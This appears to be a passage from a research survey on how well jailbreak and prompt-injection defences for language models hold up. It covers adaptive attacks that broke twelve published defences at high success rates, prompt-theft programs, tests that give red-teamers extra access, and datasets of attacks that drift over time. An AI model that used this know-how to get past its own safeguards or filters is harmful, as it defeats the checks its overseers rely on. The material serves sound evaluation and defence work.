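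These adaptive attacks are also fairly mild. GCG and PAIR both date from 2023, and the researchers did not redesign them to exploit how this defence works.

### Twelve defences attacked again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, put much more effort into the attack. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked twelve published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences guard against jailbreaks and others against prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads, such as an email.

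The researchers prepared four methods of attack. One used the model's gradients, one trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for success, and one repeatedly altered attacks and kept the best. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, the team chose the method it thought most likely to work, gave it plenty of computing power, and checked the successful attacks by hand.

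| Defence | How it works | Result of an adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks trusted text, or repeats the user's request | Over 95% success |
| RPO | Adds an optimised defensive prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
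| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters the text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden test task | Success in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

On a standard set of fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had allowed attack success rates as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign 2%. Those rates did not predict the later results. Nasr and colleagues also write that defences with near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. Their sample can't establish that, because it has hardly any defences with poor benchmark scores for comparison. It does show that a defence can have a near-zero attack success rate on fixed attacks and still have almost no resistance to a determined attacker.

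Part of the jump comes from the number of tries, since a fixed prompt gets one and a search gets many. Blind repetition alone can turn a 1% success rate into 95%, so the rise doesn't by itself prove that the attacker learned anything about the defence. Whether the attack succeeded through repetition or learning makes little difference to a real attacker who can keep trying, but it matters a lot to the owner, because limiting attempts would help against blind repetition and much less against an attack prepared elsewhere.

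The MELON results partly separate the two effects. The search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence, and 95% of the time when the researchers supplied the paper and the code. Most of the attack's success therefore did not depend on knowledge of the defence.

People, as a group, did even better than programs. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This compares one program with many people, so it doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the search. But a defence that survives an automated attack may still fail against human attackers.

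Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their attack success rates therefore can't be used to rank the defences, and attackers with small budgets would probably succeed less often. The researchers still consider filters worth having, because filters use few resources and stop unsophisticated attacks.

### Why both sets of results can be right

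Held-out attacks usually predate the defence by months or years and were designed to beat models without it. Testing on a held-out family therefore shows at most how the defence handles a shift in how attacks are generated. The attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study instead started with the finished defence and looked for attacks it would miss. It's quite possible for a defence to stop nearly all earlier attacks but very few of those designed to beat it.

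Luo and Han's first experiment shows that old attacks can fail completely on newer models. They tested three well-known jailbreaks that ask a model to play a fixed character. On Vicuna, a model from 2023, each jailbreak succeeded on at least 95% of requests within five tries, compared with 58% for plain requests. On GPT-4o, all three scored 0%, while plain requests still succeeded 7% of the time, probably because developers had trained newer models to recognise the jailbreaks. Testing GPT-4o only with such attacks would therefore make it look more robust than testing it with plain requests.

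The two kinds of test measure different risks for the filter's owner. Many people who misuse a chatbot copy a jailbreak they found online, and a good held-out score is evidence that the filter will stop copied jailbreaks missing from its training set. It is little evidence that the filter will stop someone who spends a week trying to break it in particular.

The gap between the two also varies. Obidov and colleagues' defence kept most of its advantage when two standard methods attacked it directly. Nayan and colleagues connected two prompt-theft programs to AdvGuard so that the programs could react to each refusal. The programs recovered the exact system prompt at most 1% of the time, down from between 73% and 95%. In both cases the developers tested their own defence with existing attack programs, a kind of test that Nasr and colleagues consider too weak. Both defences might withstand a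 stronger attack, but most of the twelve defences had also looked good before facing one.

### Attacks made during training

Three of the twelve defences trained a model on examples of attacks, and all three failed. Nasr and colleagues connect this to a lesson from image classifiers. They write that adversarial training has been shown to give meaningful robustness only when it optimises attacks inside the training loop, and then only for the space of attacks it searches.

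A developer who trains inside the loop searches for an attack on the current version of the model, adjusts the model to withstand it, and repeats this thousands of times. The alternative is to collect a list of attacks once and train on that. Those attacks target the original model, so they stop working after a few adjustments. The model then has little more to learn from them, even if slightly different attacks would still succeed.

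The explanation is plausible, and it fits the poor transfer from single-step to many-step attacks in deepfake detectors. But the twelve defences are limited evidence for it. The three that trained on attacks did no better or worse than defences without such training, so something other than the training method may have caused their failures.

Data Sentinel, one of the twelve, is evidence that training in the loop has limits. Its training used a minimax objective, which set the detector against the strongest attacks that a search could find. Nasr and colleagues still bypassed it in every case. Their attack presumably lay outside the space that the training had searched, which supports the second half of their claim. The Go program that went through nine rounds of attack and repair had a similar problem.

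Other results suggest that the claim is too strict if it means that training on fixed examples never helps. Obidov and colleagues used 15 plain requests and no attacks, and their defence still reduced the success of attacks aimed at it. Redwood's injury classifier became harder to attack with the highlighting tool after training only on handwritten attacks and paraphrases of them. Training in the loop can also help against attacks outside the space it searches, as when the image classifiers trained on L2 changes gained some resistance to unseen distortions.

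The evidence suggests that training on a fixed list of attacks can make a model harder to attack, but the model's score on similar lists doesn't show how much harder. Searching for new attacks during training gives better protection against the kinds of attack the search covers. However, developers can't easily know what the search covers when the attacks are reworded requests, as they can when the attacks are small changes to an image.

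### Giving testers more access than attackers

Testers who can't foresee which attacks will matter might compensate by giving themselves more access to a system than real attackers will have. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, has proposed this kind of testing, for instance by letting testers alter a model's internal state directly. Many different prompts may cause a failure through a similar internal state, so a tester who can produce that state doesn't need to find any of the prompts.

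The logic resembles a safety margin in engineering. If testers can do everything that real attackers can do and more, then the worst attack available to the testers is at least as bad as the worst one available to the attackers:

worst case over real attacks ≤ worst case over attacks with broader access

A defence that withstands the larger set of attacks also withstands the smaller one, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. We can therefore draw some conclusions about unknown attacks without assuming that they resemble known ones.

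Nasr and colleagues recommend a milder version, in which human testers know the details of every defence in the system. When the researchers attacked the filters, they gave their search program the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. Security engineers have long assumed that attackers know how a system works, since secrets tend to get out. A company may find the extra access easy to provide, because its testers could read the filter's score for every prompt while the public sees only whether the prompt went through.

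The inequality is about the worst attack that exists, though, and testers only know the worst one they found. More access enlarges the set of possible attacks, but this helps only if testers can search the larger set well, and with language models they often can't. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks using a model's gradients, which require full access, are still unreliable, and they generally recommend methods that work on the text itself. The people in their competition had limited information and feedback, but collectively beat every defence they faced. A company that gave its testers full access and a poor search method could end up with a weaker test than one that invited a few hundred people to attack its model.

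Giving testers broader access can also make a defence look worse than it is. There may be no prompt that produces the internal state that caused the failure, or the defence may depend on a secret that attackers will not learn. A failure under broad access is therefore a reason to look for a realistic attack with the same effect, but it doesn't prove that one exists. Outside testers also need the developer to agree to the access.

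## Attacks recorded as they changed over time

In the tests so far, researchers chose the attacks or recruited the people who made them. Records of real use contain attacks made over months or years by people nobody recruited, so they show the kind of change a filter's owner has to deal with. But nobody controls what changes, and an attack enters the record only if someone notices it and labels it an attack.

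This selection can hide failures. Suppose 1,000 attacks reach the company's chatbot, and the company saves the 900 that its old filter notices. A new filter blocks 891 of the saved attacks and none of the 100 that the old filter missed. The new filter then misses 1% of the attacks on record but about 11% of all 1,000.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The researchers labelled these mostly by hand and kept only general-purpose jailbreaks, which can carry any harmful request. They paired nearly every jailbreak with a different request, so that a detector couldn't do well by memorising requests.

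The other 3,000 jailbreaks were simulated using data from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. The Internet Archive had saved 188 snapshots of the votes. The researchers drew ten jailbreaks for each day from 76 templates on the site. About half the draws favoured templates with the most votes, as a newcomer might, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest. The dates therefore reflect real changes in popularity, but nobody observed these attacks being sent. Because the draws reuse the same 76 templates, they also carry much less information than 3,000 separate attacks would.

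The researchers trained a detector on the first month's data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They also tried retraining the detector every week on its own labels. The current version labels the week's prompts as attacks or harmless, the prompts join the training data with those labels, and the next version trains on everything so far. No person checks the labels after the first month. For comparison, another detector retrained on correct labels. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed when each detector raises a false alarm on 1% or 0.1% of harmless prompts:

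| Detector | Period | Missed at 1% false alarms | Missed at 0.1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained once, on the first month | All later months | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | All later months | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | All later months | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Trained once, on the first month | Last month | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | Last month | 0.3% | 0.3% |

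On a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means 10,000 false alarms and a 0.1% rate means 1,000. The benefit of retraining is clearer at the 0.1% rate. The detector trained once did worse than the retrained one at both rates, but the gap was larger than the uncertainty in its results (about 2 percentage points either way) only at 0.1%.

Retraining the detector on its own labels worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each version to label the next week's prompts correctly. It worked much less well when the detector started with one week of correct labels instead of a month. At a false alarm rate of 0.3%, that detector missed 4.5% of jailbreaks with no retraining, 4.4% with monthly retraining and 2.7% with weekly retraining. A completely new kind of attack would be worse still, because if the detector labeled it harmless, the next version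 would be trained on that mistake.

### Looking for attacks by their effects

Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system, which checks what a jailbreak does rather than how it is worded. It examines only prompts that drew a harmful reply. A language model separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt, and the system replaces that request with ten others, each asking for a different type of harm. If the replies contain at least five types of harm, the system flags the prompt as a general-purpose jailbreak.

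With false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, this system caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that drew harmful replies, fewer than the retrained detector did. But it did far better on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attack methods that were absent from the record. Of the GCG prompts that drew harmful replies, this system caught 79% and the retrained detector caught 14%. For AutoDAN, the figures were 51% and 10%.

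A detector that kept missing only 0.3% of attacks through ten months of recorded change missed about 90% of attacks from a new family. The record contained no change that large, partly because the researchers had left out automated attacks, which they considered rarer and thought required more resources to use. The fixed detector missed 5.5% of the last month's jailbreaks, but it may have done poorly on new templates, since old ones stay popular for months. If a fifth of that month's jailbreaks were new to it and it caught all the others, it would have missed more than a quarter of the new ones.

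The second system also has a drawback, because it acts only after the model has given a harmful reply. In a later paper, *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) compare a stream of attack prompts with each known attack method and raise an alarm if none of them fits. The two versions of their detector recognised 46% and 65% of unseen sources.

### Random and time-ordered splits

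A company with a log of past attacks could shuffle it, train a filter on two-thirds and test it on the rest. This would make the filter look better than it is, because the training set would include attacks that came after some of those in the test set.

Suppose the company records 100 attacks a month for six months, and its filter catches every attack in a disguise it has trained on but none in a new disguise:

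| Disguise | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fiction | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Translation | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Long conversation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 50 |

In a random split, about 53 of the 80 long conversations go into the training set, so the filter catches every attack in the test set. In a time-ordered split, the company trains on January to April and tests on May and June. The training data then contains no long conversations, and the filter misses 80 of 200 attacks, or 40%, which is how many a filter built at the end of April would have missed in use.

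But the time-ordered result depends on the cutoff date. If the company trains on January and February and tests on March and April, no new disguise appears in the test months, and the filter again misses 0%.

Real detectors can learn from very few examples, which makes the leak between training and test data in a random split worse. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained a detector on artificial prompt injections. Its accuracy was 100% on a random tenth of the data, where 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. On a test of mostly attack types absent from training, its accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 66% for calling everything an attack. Adding just 24 examples of two missing types raised its accuracy on a related test from 66.7% to 96.5%. The experiment held out attack types rather than later months, but a random split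 of dated attacks leaks in the same way.

### Android malware

The best-documented comparison with time-ordered data comes from malicious phone apps. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, retested two published detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

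Precision is the share of flagged apps that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious apps that the detector flags.

| Test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of close variants, and a detector trained on one variant may recognise many others. A random split is likely to put at least one member of each family in the training set, but in real use new families keep appearing.

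The proportion of malware also affects the scores. When Pendlebury and colleagues made 90% of the apps malicious in both training and testing, the time-ordered scores rose to 0.94 and 0.96, close to the 0.95 that a classifier would get by calling every app malicious.

Later studies found similar losses. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) used 259,230 apps from five years. Drebin's score fell from 0.85 with a random split to 0.47 with a time-ordered one, and a neural network using the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.36. In *Moirae* (2026), a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 was 92% accurate on apps from 2017 and 62% on apps from 2021. Newer benchmarks such as *McNdroid* (2026), with 858,859 samples, include time-ordered splits.

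But testing on later data doesn't by itself make a score reliable. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained malware detectors on one year of apps and tested them on the next, for four pairs of years. On one collection of apps, the detector Drebin had an average F1 over the test year of 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80. Another detector, MalScan, scored 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83, well below Drebin in three tests and slightly above it in the fourth. The researchers call this dependence on the choice of years "temporal luck" and recommend averaging over several ways of splitting the data by time. Scores also depended on the collection, as Drebin never scored below 0.85 on a second one covering the same years.

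Part of the difference may come from how the collections define malware. The first counts an app as malicious if at least four antivirus programs flag it, and the second requires 15. Even the lower threshold leaves out more than 56% of the suspicious apps in AndroZoo, the large public archive that many of these studies use. Some of the excluded apps are probably harmless ones that one program flagged by mistake, but others may be malware that most antivirus programs miss.

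Where the apps come from matters even more. Drebin scored 0.90 when the harmless apps came from Google Play and the malicious ones from other app shops, but only 0.08 when Chow and colleagues swapped the sources in the test set, so it had mostly learned to recognise the shop. *JailbreaksOverTime* may have a milder form of this problem, because its harmless prompts come from WildChat and nearly all its jailbreaks come from elsewhere.

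### Benchmark prompts and real traffic

Developers who have no record of real attacks use benchmarks, but it is hard to know how closely these resemble real attacks. Kaur measured word overlap between prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard sets of harmful requests, and queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that the benchmark prompts don't resemble ordinary users' queries. A measure based on meaning gave nearly the same result, with an average similarity of 0.19 within the benchmarks and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and user queries.

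These averages alone are weaker evidence than they look, because ordinary users ask about so many things that two of their own queries probably have little in common. Even a typical user query might therefore score low against the rest. Kaur also found a separation using measures that compare whole collections, but on those measures the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries. This suggests that even switching benchmarks is a substantial shift.

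A set of attacks should look different from ordinary traffic, so AdvBench could be very unlike ordinary traffic and still resemble what attackers send. Kaur considers a large collection of real attack traffic a higher priority than bigger benchmarks.

### Which attacks get recorded

In October 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues published such a collection for prompt injection in *BrowseSafe++*. They gathered injections from webpages visited between September 2025 and September 2026 by a browser agent, a program that reads and acts on websites for its user. The final dataset has 38,675 attacked pages, 32,187 of which contain injections found on real websites.

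The researchers considered a page for the real-world part only if an existing classifier flagged it or its text matched one of 25 patterns, which gave about 1.15 million candidates. After removing duplicates, they asked each of three language models twice whether a page contained an injection, and kept the page if at least four of the six answers were yes. Only 58,036 pages passed, and later checks removed many of those. Repeated voting is a sensible way to remove false alarms, but it also removes attacks that current models often miss.

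The effect on the record is hard to judge. For example, only 17 of the 38,675 attacks hide their instructions in an encoding. Attackers may rarely use encodings on webpages, or the classifier and the patterns may rarely detect them. A developer who assumed the first explanation could ignore a real weakness.

Most recorded attacks were also weak. The injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks when replayed unchanged against seven agents, and on 31% to 95% after a program revised them in response to each agent.

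*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) covers more than two million conversations. A conversation counted as a jailbreak attempt if the user's messages were scored automatically as toxic, and as a success if the replies were too. In WildChat, the toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed about the same over time, while replies became less toxic in June 2023. Creo and colleagues attribute that drop to model updates and argue against the idea of an escalating arms race.

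Their rule would miss a harmful request in polite language, which many disguises are designed to produce. A new disguise can also be as toxic and complex as the one it replaces. Their results are therefore compatible with the drift Piet and colleagues found.

### Drift or a response to the defence

These records can show how large past shifts were and how quickly they happened. If the company repeats a time-ordered test with many cut-off dates, it can see how much a filter's performance usually drops over three months and how much it dropped in the worst three-month period. These figures are a reasonable forecast if attacks keep changing at the same pace. The records also provide some of the probabilities needed to calculate the bounds for a shifted generator, but only for past attacks that someone noticed.

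They can't show why the attacks changed. Suppose translation falls from 60% of recorded attacks in June to 20% in July, and the company had improved its filter's handling of translation on 1 July. Attackers may have noticed and switched to something else. Or they may have read about a newer trick and would have switched anyway. To tell these apart, the company would need to know what people would have sent if the filter had stayed the same, which its log doesn't contain. (The improved filter may also have changed which attacks the company notices.)

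Someone who rewords a prompt a minute after a refusal is probably responding to the filter, but the company can't tell from its logs whether someone worked out a new wording on another service. The company could compare its attacks with those on a competitor that didn't change its filter in July, but attackers share tricks, so one company's filter can affect the attacks on another. Randomly assigning users to the old or the new filter would be more informative, but that is an experiment, and attackers could still pass on what they learned to people in the other group.

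*JailbreaksOverTime* avoids part of this problem because the researchers built their detector after the attacks, so none of the rise in misses to 5.5% can come from attackers in 2023 adapting to it. Attackers did respond to other defences. JailbreakChat's users voted for prompts that worked on the chatbots of the time, so different safety training at OpenAI would probably have made different prompts popular. If a company installed the detector, attackers would have a reason to find prompts that beat it too, and without retraining it would probably miss more than 5.5%.
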